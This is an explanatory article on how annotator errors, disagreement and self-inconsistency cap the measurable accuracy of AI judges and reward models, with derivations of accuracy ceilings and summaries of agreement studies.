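# How Errors and Disagreement in Human Labels Limit the Measured Accuracy of AI Judges

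## How AI judges are checked against human labels

An AI judge is a language model or reward model that grades or compares the outputs of other models. Developers use judges for questions whose answers no program can check, such as whether a chatbot's reply is helpful or whether a long research report covers its subject. People can answer these questions, but they are slow and expensive, while a judge can evaluate thousands of outputs in an afternoon. Developers therefore use judges to produce many of the scores they publish for new models, and also to provide the reward signal in training.

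Researchers usually check an AI judge by collecting human labels for a sample of outputs, running the judge on the same sample and counting the matches. The human labels serve as the answer key, but annotators, the people who write them, make mistakes and disagree with one another on many items. Even a perfect judge would therefore score below 100%, and the highest score it could be expected to get is the test's accuracy ceiling.

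### Language-model judges and reward models

A language-model judge is an ordinary chat model with a grading instruction. It receives a prompt, one or two responses and often a list of criteria, and it writes a verdict. A reward model outputs a number instead. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built a reward model from a language model in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT. They removed the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into words, and trained the rest to return a single score for a prompt and response.

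The training data for a reward model consists of preference pairs. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, list the parts of a pair: a prompt, two responses, and a label that marks one response as the better. Training pushes the score of the preferred response above the score of the other. The gap between the two scores, r_A and r_B, gives the model's estimate of how likely a person is to prefer response A:

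$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If a reward model gives responses A and B the same score, it predicts a 50% chance that the person prefers A. If A scores 2 points higher, the predicted chance is 88%. To use the model as a judge, a researcher scores both responses and picks the one with the higher score. Such a model depends on human labels in both training and testing.

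### One pair, three annotators

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied pairs of responses where annotators disagreed about which was better. For one pair, the user had asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is 356 words long and lists factors to consider, while the other is 53 words long and essentially says that it depends on the person.

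Suppose a team shows three annotators a pair of responses, one short and one long. Two prefer the short response and one prefers the long one, so by majority vote the short response becomes the gold label, meaning the label that the test set treats as correct. If the AI judge picks the long response, the team counts an error, with the same weight as if all three annotators had picked the short one. If one of the two annotators who picked the short response were replaced by someone who preferred the long one for its detail, the judge's verdict would count as correct.

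*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes other ways to handle disagreement, in which annotators discuss each case, another annotator breaks the tie, or researchers drop the items that people found hardest. Some researchers reserve "gold" for expert labels and call a majority label "silver", as *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) notes. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), the major public preference datasets provide only one label per pair, either from a single annotator or merged from several, so users cannot tell whether a merged label came from a 3–0 or a 2–1 vote.

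A judge's score can change substantially depending on which reference it is compared with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of judges on medical tasks, reports agreement with experts of 66% to 96% across 13 studies, with a median of 83%. It also describes one judge that matched at least one expert 83% of the time but matched the majority of experts only 51% of the time. The first measure is generous because, when experts disagree on an item, almost any verdict will match at least one of them.

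### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two sets of labels match. It is easy to understand, but it gives credit for luck. Two people who answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if each side assigned labels at its usual rates without looking at the items. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

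*CheckerBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write bug-finding tools, compared a judge, Claude Opus 5, with the majority of three human labels on 600 yes-or-no items. The two matched on 92.67% of them. The judge answered yes 334 times and the human majority 332 times, so they would both answer yes by chance on about 30.8% of items and both answer no on about 19.8%. The agreement expected by chance, p_e, is therefore 0.506, and kappa is (0.9267 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506), or 0.852.

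Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one answer is rare. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) asked annotators whether messages written by an AI assistant leaked private information and whether they omitted something relevant. Raw agreement was similar, at 78.4% on leaks and 75.8% on omissions, but kappa was 0.558 on leaks and 0.120 on omissions. Annotators marked only 16.5% of the messages as omitting anything, and two people who each ticked that box at random 16.5% of the time would agree on 72% of items, which is only slightly below the observed 75.8%.

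Krippendorff's alpha is related to kappa and can be used with any number of annotators, even if some of them didn't label every item. Kraus and Kroll recommend such chance-corrected measures over simple percent agreement. Many papers on AI judges still report percent agreement first, usually with kappa beside it.

### Why annotators disagree

Some disagreement comes from slips and inattention. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, released a large set of preference pairs in 2022. In one pair, a user asks how to study for a test efficiently, and the label marks "That's a tough one" as a better answer than a paragraph of sensible advice. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, found the pair by training ten reward models on the data and looking for labels that strongly contradicted the models' average score. Presumably someone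 clicked the wrong button, since it is hard to imagine anyone preferring that answer.

Unclear instructions and hard items produce disagreement even among careful people. For Anthropic's dataset, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues deliberately let crowd workers mostly decide for themselves what "helpful" meant, so two attentive workers could be answering different questions. *Safe RLHF* (2023) gives an idea of how much the wording matters. Its crowd workers agreed 61.65% of the time when asked for one overall preference. When they were asked about helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.00% and 66.53%.

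Sometimes the question is clear but the two responses are almost equally good. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, a user wants help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program the user is looking for. The average score gap across the ten reward models was 0.0027. Annotators can also lack the information they need. In the *PrivacyAlign* study, they saw the two messages but not the long record of emails and files behind them, so they judged omissions largely by what the other message contained.

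Annotators have real differences of view when they understand the task, pay attention and still want different things. The necklace pair is one example. Another is a pair in which a user asks about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and one response refuses while the other answers. In two datasets, Zhang and colleagues found that annotators took opposite sides in 39% and 24% of the pairs. Length played a part in roughly four in ten of the disagreements they examined by hand. They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than annotator error.

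The researchers read each pair after the fact and assigned it plausible causes from a list of ten. The list's category for errors covers mistakes in the responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, but there is no category for careless labeling. The label looks the same whether an annotator prefers short answers or gave up halfway through 356 words. The finding is therefore good evidence that disagreements usually have a sensible explanation available, but weaker evidence that this explanation is the true one.

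Other researchers classify the sources of disagreement differently. Harvey and colleagues count five (error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity), while *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts them by whether they lie in the data, the task or the annotator. For checking a judge, the important distinction is whether the item has a right label. If an annotator slips, the item still has a right label, which a second look could recover. If the instruction is unclear, the item may have no settled label until somebody rewrites the question. Where people differ in their views, there may be no single right label.

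Harvey and colleagues point out that even when annotators agree, they may all have misread the concept in the same way. Bai and colleagues saw something similar in their crowd workers, who often preferred responses with web links that did not work. Such labels would lower the measured accuracy of a judge that tested the links and raise that of a judge that shared the workers' preference.

### Agreement rates in preference datasets

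The most quoted figure from the early work is the agreement of about 63% that Bai and colleagues reported between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. It does not measure how often crowd workers agreed with one another. The figure is based on about 320 test examples, which the researchers suspected were an unlucky sample because their reward model also scored several points lower on them than on the full test set. They had also chosen the workers for the quality of their writing and had not screened them for agreement.

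Ouyang and colleagues reported higher agreement rates at OpenAI in the same year. The contractors who labeled the training data had passed a screening test, and they agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). A second group, who had not taken the test, agreed 77.3% of the time. If agreement measured only the quality of the annotators, one would expect the screened group to have agreed more often.

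Recent agreement rates are not much higher. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had experts with at least a master's degree compare 5,651 pairs of long AI-written research reports, with three experts labeling each pair. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.412. All three agreed on 57.8% of pairs, so about 42% of the majority labels come from a two-to-one vote. *TaP* (2025) found human agreement close to 80% on 300 pairs with a tie option. In *PrivacyAlign*, agreement on overall preferences was 78.1%.

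Ranking these groups of annotators by their percentages would be a mistake, because the teams chose their pairs so differently. Lv and colleagues threw out reports with obvious faults and kept the two best for each question, because they thought easy pairs teach a model little. Tamber and colleagues did nearly the reverse, keeping a pair only if most of their AI judges already agreed that one response was better. Better models make the percentages even harder to compare, since two good responses are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one.

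Filtering labels after they are collected changes measured agreement even more. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, of 0.890 over 40,476 pairs. They calculated it after keeping only the three annotations per pair that agreed best and dropping the pairs on which even those three were far apart. For HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the same series, Zhang and colleagues restored the high-disagreement pairs and got 0.389. The two datasets differ in other ways too, but a figure like 0.890 measures agreement among the labels left after filtering and is weak evidence of how often people agree before it.

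Researchers use human agreement rates to excuse a model's errors. The best model that Lv and colleagues trained matched the majority label on 65.68% of the test pairs. They compare this with the 71.4% agreement between experts and infer that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous pairs rather than from the model. The two totals don't establish this, because a model could score 65.68% while missing many pairs on which all three experts agreed.

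Some disagreements with human labels are clearly the judge's errors. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) compared three language models' choices with human choices and found agreement of around 70%. The two responses appeared in random order, and people picked the second one almost exactly half the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked it more than 60% of the time. Because of that gap, the model and the human labels must differ on at least one pair in ten, however accurate the labels are.

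Most published scores come with less information about the reliability of the human labels. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on AI agents for dementia care, a judge matched the majority of three annotators on 81.3% of 400 pairs. The annotators agreed with each other only moderately, with a kappa of 0.52 in the version for three or more people. *KoAGE* (2026), a test of how well models handle new Korean words, also reports 81.3% agreement for its judge, but on 150 items and against one human expert. Because each item has only one label, the sample cannot show how often a second expert would have disagreed with the first. An agreement rate of about 80% does not by itself show how much of the remaining 20% is due to the judge's errors.

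## How disagreement limits measured accuracy: derivation and simulation

Suppose two annotators agree on 81% of the items in a judge benchmark. A perfect judge would match one annotator's labels on between 81% and 89% of the items. The ceiling depends on whether the disagreements are spread evenly across all the items or fall mostly on a few that nobody can settle. Many researchers have treated the human agreement rate, here 81%, as the highest score any system could get, which is usually too low.

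### When every item is equally hard

The simplest case has two possible labels, one of them correct, as when a judge picks the better of two responses. Each annotator mislabels every item with probability e, independently of the other annotators. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) studies how an algorithm can learn from training examples that contain errors, whereas in a judge benchmark the errors are in the answer key.

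Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate A is

$$A = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

A perfect judge is always right. It matches an annotator whenever the annotator is right too, so the accuracy ceiling C is 1 − e. A judge that is right with probability a also matches the annotator when both are wrong, which makes its expected score S

$$S = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)a$$

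Researchers can't observe e directly, but they can measure A and solve for e:

$$e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

Human annotators agreed 81% of the time on MT-Bench, an early benchmark for AI judges. With A = 0.81, √(2A − 1) is 0.787 and the error rate e is about 0.106. Each annotator is therefore wrong on roughly one item in nine, and a perfect judge would score about 89%.

The same formula gives the score of an imperfect judge. A judge that is truly right 90% of the time would score 81.5%, and one that is right 80% of the time would score 73.6%. The true gap of 10 points shrinks to 7.9 because label noise multiplies every gap between judges by the shrinkage factor, 1 − 2e, which is 0.787 here. At 60% agreement the factor is 0.45, and the same two judges would score 4.5 points apart. When the two labels are equally common, chance agreement is 50%, so 2A − 1 equals kappa and the shrinkage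 factor is the square root of kappa.

Under these assumptions, the better judge still has the higher expected score. The noise mainly increases the number of items needed to tell the two apart. In *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, Lam and Stork (2003) calculated how many noisy test items are equivalent to one perfectly labeled item, and found the number surprisingly low at realistic error rates. For the judge with 90% true accuracy, about 2.7 labels with a known error rate of 10.6% give as precise an estimate of its accuracy as one perfect label.

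An annotator, scored as if they were a judge, has a true accuracy of 1 − e, here 89%, but gets only 81% against another annotator's labels. A judge that also scores 81% is therefore about as accurate as a single annotator and still has room to improve.

### When some items are harder than others

Annotators make errors at different rates on different items. Almost everyone would prefer a paragraph of study advice to "That's a tough one", while two similar questions about a running routine might split people evenly. To allow for this, let m be the chance that a randomly chosen annotator gives an item's more likely label. It ranges from 0.5, where both labels are equally likely, to 1, where everyone gives the same label. A perfect judge is now one that always gives the more likely label.

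Two annotators agree on an item with probability m² + (1 − m)², and the perfect judge matches an annotator with probability m. Averaging over all the items gives

$$A = \text{average of } \left[m^2 + (1-m)^2\right], \qquad C = \text{average of } m$$

*Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) starts from the same result, expressed as an error rate. The lowest error rate any classifier can reach, known as the Bayes error, is the average probability of the less likely label. The ceiling C is 1 minus the Bayes error.

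Both limits on C follow quickly if m is replaced by d = 2m − 1, the margin by which annotators favor the likelier label. If 80% of annotators prefer one response and 20% the other, d is 0.6. The two averages become

$$A = \frac{1 + \text{average of } d^2}{2}, \qquad C = \frac{1 + \text{average of } d}{2}$$

Since d lies between 0 and 1, d² is never larger than d, and so A can't be larger than C. The two are equal only if every d is exactly 0 or 1, meaning that every item is either certain or a coin flip. For the upper limit, the average of d² is at least the square of the average of d, with the difference being the variance of d. The average of d is therefore at most the square root of 2A − 1, and

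$$A \;\le\; C \;\le\; \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

The ceiling is highest in the equal-error case, where d is the same for every item. Any variation in difficulty lowers it.

The upper limit on C is equivalent to a classic 1960s result about the nearest-neighbor rule, which labels a new item by copying the label of the most similar known item. With unlimited data, the two items are practically identical, so copying the label is like asking a second annotator, and the rule's error rate equals the human disagreement rate, 1 − A. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved a limit on this error rate in terms of the lowest possible error rate, and rearranging their inequality gives the upper limit on C. Devroye (1981) gives a short proof in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* using Jensen's inequality, which generalizes the fact about squares used above.

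At 81% agreement, the ceiling can be anywhere from 81% to 89%. Three ways of spreading the difficulty all produce this agreement rate:

| How annotators label the items | Ceiling against one annotator | Ceiling against the majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| On every item, 89.4% give the likelier label | 89.4% | 96.9% |
| Half the items are certain; on the rest, 74.5% give the likelier label | 87.2% | 91.9% |
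| 62% of items are certain and 38% are coin flips | 81.0% | 81.0% |

The range is widest, at 12.5 points, when agreement is 62.5%, and it narrows as agreement rises above that. The ceiling lies between 70% and 82% at 70% agreement, and between 95% and 97% at 95% agreement. Many preference datasets have agreement rates at which the range is wide.

*From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) uses the model in which every item is either certain or a coin flip. Annotators always agree on easy items and choose at random on hard ones. In one example, two annotators label 1,000 items and agree on 900, with both labels equally common. Random choices agree half the time, so the 100 disagreements suggest that about 200 items are hard and that the annotators agreed by chance on the other 100. A perfect judge would match one annotator on the 800 easy items and half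 of the 200 hard ones, or 90% in total, which is the same as the human agreement rate.

In this example, testing judges only on the 900 items where the annotators agreed still leaves about 100 random labels, so the ceiling on the filtered set is 94.4%. Allowing for chance variation, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman estimate with 95% confidence that at most 13.8% of the agreed labels come from coin flips.

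When items vary in difficulty, no single shrinkage factor applies to all of them. If a judge gives the less likely label on an item, its expected score on that item falls by d. The drop is 1 point on an item where everyone agrees, 0.2 points on a 60–40 item, and zero on a 50–50 item. Two judges that choose the less likely label equally often can therefore get different scores if one of them does so mostly on hard items.

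### What more labels per item can and cannot fix

Many benchmarks compare the judge with a majority label instead of one annotator's label. If each annotator errs independently with probability e on every item, the majority of three is wrong with probability 3e² − 2e³. At 81% agreement, this probability is about 3.2%, so the ceiling on measured accuracy rises from 89% to 97%. With five annotators, the ceiling would be 99%.

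Adding annotators doesn't help on items where either label is equally likely, because the majority of three random labels is still random. If 38% of the items are like this, the ceiling stays at 81% however many people vote. So at an agreement rate of 81%, the ceiling against the majority of three can be anywhere from 81% to 97%.

Agreement between experts on Lv and colleagues' research-report pairs was 71.4%. If the labels fit the assumptions above, the ceiling on accuracy against the majority label is between 71% and 92%. Their best model, at 65.68%, would then be 6 to 26 points below the ceiling. That range is too wide to show how much of the model's error comes from ambiguous pairs.

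Three labels per pair don't show whether the disagreements are concentrated on hard items, at least when the two responses appear in random order. The share of pairs on which all three annotators agree is then always (3A − 1)/2, which at 81% agreement is 71.5% for every row of the table. Five labels per pair do show the difference. If every item had the same error rate, about 9% of items would get 3–2 votes, while a mixture of certain items and coin flips would produce them on about 24%. A team that wants to know its own ceiling would learn more from five labels on a sample of pairs than from a third label on all of them.

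Researchers can also estimate m for each item as the share of annotators who chose the more popular label. With few labels per item, this tends to overestimate m. If annotators are equally likely to choose either label, the true m is 50%, but three labels always split 3–0 or 2–1, so the more popular label's share averages 75%. At 81% agreement with three labels per item, averaging the shares over all items would give an estimated ceiling of 90.5%, above the highest possible value of 89.4%. Ishida and colleagues prove that such estimates are generally biased and that the bias disappears as the number of labels per item grows.

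The method used to estimate an accuracy ceiling can determine whether a system appears to have reached it. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) analyzed GoEmotions, a collection of short texts with about 3.4 annotators each, using seven emotion categories. The ceiling was about 74% when estimated from raw vote shares, and 61% with an estimator that corrects for the small number of votes per text. The classifier under test was right about 61% of the time, so it was 13 points below the ceiling by the first estimate and had reached it by the second.

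Inoshita then tried to separate annotator errors from real ambiguity. Combining this separation with the raw vote shares raised the ceiling to about 80%. The only conclusion that held under all the methods was that at least about 33% of the classifier's errors were unavoidable. Detecting emotions is a different task from judging responses, and seven categories make estimation harder than two, but judge benchmarks also commonly use three labels per item.

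### What the formulas assume

The formulas treat annotators as exchangeable, meaning that the person who wrote the gold label comes from the same pool as the people whose agreement was measured. If one of two annotators is always right and the other is wrong on 19% of items, they agree on 81% of items. A perfect judge would score 100% against the first and 81% against the second, and its average of 90.5% is higher than the upper limit for exchangeable annotators. Likewise, the agreement rate between two crowd workers doesn't give the ceiling for a test whose gold labels come from experts.

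Annotators' errors must also be independent. If every annotator makes the same mistake on an item, m is 1 and the item looks clear. If this happens on 5% of the items, as it might with the broken web links that Bai and colleagues' crowd workers liked, agreement remains high but a judge that is always right loses 5 points of measured accuracy. The ceiling C is the score of a judge that predicts what these annotators will choose, including their shared mistakes.

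The formula for an imperfect judge also assumes that, among items with the same true label, the judge's errors are unrelated to the human errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) states this explicitly. The assumption is often doubtful, since people and models may mislabel the same difficult items or accept the same convincing but bad answers.

A judge's measured accuracy depends heavily on whether its errors are independent of the annotator's. If the judge has 90% true accuracy and the annotator errs 10.6% of the time, the judge scores 81.5% when their errors are independent, about 99% when it errs only where the annotator also errs, and 79% when the two never err on the same item. Lam and Stork derive upper and lower limits on a classifier's true error rate when its errors depend on the labeler's. Without knowing how the errors overlap, a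 researcher cannot tell whether noisy labels have lowered or raised the judge's score.

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman describe a simulation by Dennis Reidsma and Jean Carletta in which random label errors often lowered a classifier's measured performance below its true performance. When an annotator overused one category and the classifier learned to do the same, the measured performance was often too high.

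Errors can also be more common for one label than for the other. Choi and colleagues therefore use two rates for human annotators, one for how often they accept a correct answer and one for how often they accept an incorrect answer. The distinction matters most when one label is rare. If 10% of messages leak private information, and annotators miss 30% of the leaks and wrongly flag 2% of the other messages, a perfect judge would match the annotators on 95.2% of the messages. A judge that never reports a leak would match them on 91.2%, only 4 points lower.

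Finally, the ceiling is an average over many items. On a test with 150 items and a ceiling of 89%, a perfect judge could easily score 85% or 94% by chance. The agreement rate is also uncertain: if researchers observe 81% agreement on 150 items, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to 87%, and the upper limit on the ceiling from 85% to 93%.

No judge can beat the ceiling by being better at the task, because the ceiling is the accuracy of the best possible predictor of these labels. A score well above it on a large test is a sign that something has gone wrong. Ishida and colleagues mention overfitting to the test set as a possible cause. Inoshita treats such a result as a warning that the ceiling estimate is too low, that the classifier has had access to the test labels, or that the ceiling and the score were calculated against different kinds of labels.

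### Whether human agreement is itself the ceiling

The idea that human agreement limits machine performance was common long before AI judges. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, found it stated explicitly in six papers on language processing, some by prominent researchers. None of the six cited a source for it. Boguslav and Cohen and a professional search service looked for a study that had established it and found none.

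A judge can agree with human annotators more often than they agree with each other, even if they agree with each other only 81% of the time. Two annotators can disagree because either one made an error, but an annotator and a perfect judge disagree only when the annotator is wrong. Human agreement (A) is therefore the lowest value that the ceiling (C) can take, so A ≤ C. The two are equal only when, on each item, annotators are either certain to choose the same label or equally likely to choose either one.

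Boguslav and Cohen also looked for systems that scored higher than the agreement among their annotators. They found 20 in six papers, on tasks such as identifying medical terms in clinical notes and detecting heart attacks from health records. For these systems, the median agreement was 0.75 and the median performance was 0.836.

Most of these comparisons use different measures for people and machines. Human agreement is usually reported as kappa, while nearly all the systems' scores are F1 scores. F1 combines the share of a system's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds, and unlike kappa, it doesn't correct for chance agreement. Boguslav and Cohen argue that the two measures coincide in tasks such as marking names in a text, where chance agreement is close to zero. But one of the six papers is about detecting lies in court testimony, where two people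 could easily agree by chance and the annotators' kappa was between 0.01 and 0.20. Some of the 20 systems may therefore be ahead because of the choice of measure.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, avoided this problem by simulating the annotators and using the same measures for both comparisons. Each item was a single number x, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Two annotators independently gave it the label 1 with probability

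$$P(\text{label } 1) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-x)}$$

An annotator would label an item 1 about 88% of the time if x = 2 and half the time if x = 0. Both annotators labeled the same 100 test items and split 1,000 training items between them. The researchers trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on the combined training labels and repeated the whole procedure 100 times.

The model agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other. Its average F1 was 0.67, against 0.58 between the annotators, and its kappa was about 0.35, against 0.16. The model had learned which label was more likely for each x and always chose it, while the annotators sometimes chose the less likely one. Both simulated annotators followed the same rule, so they could also represent one person labeling the test twice, which means that a person's agreement with their own earlier labels doesn't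 limit a model's measured agreement either.

The formulas above predict these results closely. For Richie and colleagues' annotators, the expected agreement rate is 58.7% and the ceiling is 67.5%. Since both labels are equally common, these correspond to kappas of 0.17 and 0.35. The trained model had essentially reached the ceiling, so a better classifier could not have scored much higher.

Richie and colleagues then made the simulation more realistic. They gave the annotators opposite biases, so that one was more inclined to answer 1 and the other 0. They also made the annotators more consistent and let them use a second variable that was not available to the model. In half of the settings, the model's answers were partly random instead of always being the more likely label. They ran 400 simulations for each of the 54 settings produced by combining all the options.

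The model's average F1 was higher than the annotators' in 46 of the 54 settings. Larger differences in bias increased its lead because the model learned a compromise between the two annotators, which was closer to each of them than they were to each other. The model also stayed ahead in the setting that the researchers considered realistic, where the annotators had a small difference in bias and a kappa of 0.61, and the missing variable had a modest influence on their labels.

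The model fell below the annotators in eight settings, and in all of them it lacked the second variable. In seven, it also chose its answers partly at random. In the eighth, the annotators were highly consistent, there was no difference in bias, and the missing variable had a strong influence. These annotators could agree because they shared information that the model did not have.

An AI judge could score below human agreement for similar reasons. Its verdict may change between runs on the same pair, or it may lack information about what the annotators were told to value. A reward model trained on labels from the same pool of annotators is fairly close to the simulated model, since it can learn their average preference. A chat model with a grading instruction has not been trained on those labels, so it may score well below human agreement even where the ceiling is far above that agreement.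 The simulation also used one or two numbers per item, which are much easier to learn from than a pair of long responses.

Human agreement still helps predict model performance. Across the runs of Richie and colleagues' first experiment, agreement between the annotators correlated with the model's performance at 0.48. When the annotators happened to choose the likelier label more often, they matched both each other and the model more often. In published results, Boguslav and Cohen found a correlation of 0.513 across all systems. The correlation was 0.807 among systems that beat human agreement, but selection inflates this figure because, when agreement is high, only systems with even higher scores can enter the group.

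The formulas give a similar result, because both the upper and lower limits on the ceiling rise with agreement. The ceiling is at most 72% for a benchmark with 60% agreement, and at least 95% for one with 95% agreement. Low agreement is therefore a good reason to expect low scores, even from an excellent judge.

Researchers still describe human agreement as a ceiling. *SkillSelect-Serve* (2026), a paper on recommending tools to AI agents, calls the agreement between two annotators who graded relevance and risk a "human ceiling". Their kappas were 0.965 and 0.927, so the mistake makes little difference there, but it can matter more when agreement is lower. Richie and colleagues give the example of SimLex-999, a test of how well models capture word similarity. Its creators collected new human ratings partly because existing models had reached the supposed ceiling on older tests. A developer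 who stops improving a judge at 81% measured accuracy because people also agree 81% of the time could be giving up as much as 8 points.

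## Experiments on how stable annotators' own judgments are

Two annotators may disagree on 19% of items because their own answers change from day to day, or because each consistently prefers different things. Both cases can produce the same accuracy ceiling, but the labels mean different things. If someone comparing the same two responses prefers A on Monday and B on Thursday, a judge can match only one of those labels. If one person always prefers short answers and another always prefers long ones, both may have good reasons.

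Researchers tell these cases apart by giving the same person the same item again later. Intra-annotator agreement is the share of items that get the same label both times. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, makes a similar distinction between errors, such as slips of attention, and variation among labels that are all plausible. The two distinctions don't match exactly, because Plank counts an annotator's own uncertainty as plausible variation. In an answer key with one label per item, however, an annotator's inconsistency is noise whatever its cause.

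### Noise within a person and differences between people

Let p be the chance that a particular person chooses response A on a particular item. That person gives the same answer twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². Averaging this over people and items gives the intra-annotator agreement, A_self. If A_between is the agreement between two different people, then

$$A_{\text{self}} - A_{\text{between}} = 2 \times \text{variance of } p \text{ across people, averaged over items}$$

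If all annotators choose by tossing a coin, they agree with themselves 50% of the time and with each other 50% of the time, so the gap between the two rates is zero. If half the annotators always choose A and the other half always choose B, two different annotators still agree about half the time, but each agrees with themselves 100% of the time. The gap is then 50 points, and all of the disagreement comes from stable differences between annotators.

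The calculation assumes that people answer afresh the second time. Remembering and repeating a first answer raises A_self, while a lasting change of mind lowers it.

*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) measured how well annotators agreed with each other and with their own earlier labels on four language tasks. Crowd workers judged whether texts were offensive, whether they were positive, negative or objective, whether one sentence followed from another (textual entailment), and whether a word referred to something (anaphora). Sixteen people completed both the first round and a second round two weeks later, in which they labeled the same items again.

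| Task | Agreement between two people | Agreement with oneself | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% | 6.1 |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% | 5.6 |
| Textual entailment | 58.6% | 72.6% | 14.0 |
| Anaphora | 76.2% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% | 7.5 |

Pairs of annotators disagreed on 33.3% of items, and individual annotators disagreed with their own earlier labels on 25.8%. Individual inconsistency therefore accounts for a little over three quarters of the disagreement between annotators. Even the most consistent annotator repeated only 81.5% of their labels, so a few careless workers can't explain the inconsistency. But for each task, the researchers chose 50 items because earlier annotators had disagreed on them, so people are probably more consistent on an ordinary dataset.

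For offensive language, which has two labels, the formulas for the accuracy ceiling apply to both agreement rates. A judge that gives one verdict for everybody has a ceiling between 68% and 80%. A judge that knew each annotator's habits perfectly and adapted its verdicts to them would have a ceiling between 74% and 85%.

Abercrombie and colleagues wanted to use the rates at which annotators agree with each other and with themselves to identify why individual items are labelled inconsistently. They expected an item to be subjective if people disagree with each other but are consistent themselves, and ambiguous or difficult if they are also inconsistent themselves. To test this, two postdoctoral researchers sorted items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward. Their categories had no significant relationship with the agreement rates. However, the two researchers often disagreed with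 each other, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task, so the test may have failed because their categories were unreliable.

*Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), which studies the entailment task, puts more weight on differences between people. Its annotators could choose several labels for an item but chose only one in 83% of their responses. This suggests, according to the paper, that much of the variation lies between individuals who each have a clear view. Entailment also has the largest gap in the table, which is consistent with that interpretation. However, a person can be sure of an answer and still give a different one later. Abercrombie and colleagues' annotators gave a different answer after two weeks on 27% of the entailment items.

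Few researchers check whether annotators give the same item the same label when they see it again. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported this consistency, called intra-annotator agreement. Over half of the 56 were about machine translation. Most of the papers that gave the time between repeats had repeated the items within the same session, when annotators may still remember their answers.

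### Repeated choices between AI responses

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one response drew on stored personal information about them. Three days later, ten of these people repeated 75 of their comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of the 75 (68.0%).

The same person judged each pair both times, based on which answer they would rather receive, so differences in taste between people can't explain the changes. The responses in each pair weren't near-duplicates either, because a language model had selected the pairs with the most substantial differences. Some of the changes may be mild, though, because a person who first preferred one response and later rated the two "about the same" would also count as inconsistent.

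People were more consistent when they had called one response "much better" (73.9% of 46 comparisons) than when they had called it "slightly better" (58.6% of 29). With so few comparisons, this gap could easily be chance. The researchers nonetheless tested their models only on the "much better" pairs, where a language-model judge predicted people's choices 59.6% of the time and a reward model trained on the study's data did so 72.8% of the time.

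The ceiling on measured accuracy is between 73.9%, the rate at which people repeated their own strong preferences, and about 85%. The trained model's accuracy is close to the lower figure. The language-model judge's accuracy is below this range, so inconsistent labels probably don't explain all of its errors. But the repeat rate is based on only 46 repeats, and the true rate could plausibly be as low as 60%.

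Other tasks give more stable results. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. They agreed with each other only modestly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.373 for overall similarity, but individual annotators' ratings were highly stable when the same pairs reappeared after a long delay and in reverse order. Much of the disagreement seems to come from annotators consistently using the scale differently from one another.

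Even an expert's labels can change when the expert repeats the task. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each segment's role in the story. The expert did this three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Although the expert had invented the labeling scheme, kappa between the repeated labels was only 0.17 to 0.29. The segment boundaries were more stable, at 0.47 to 0.73.

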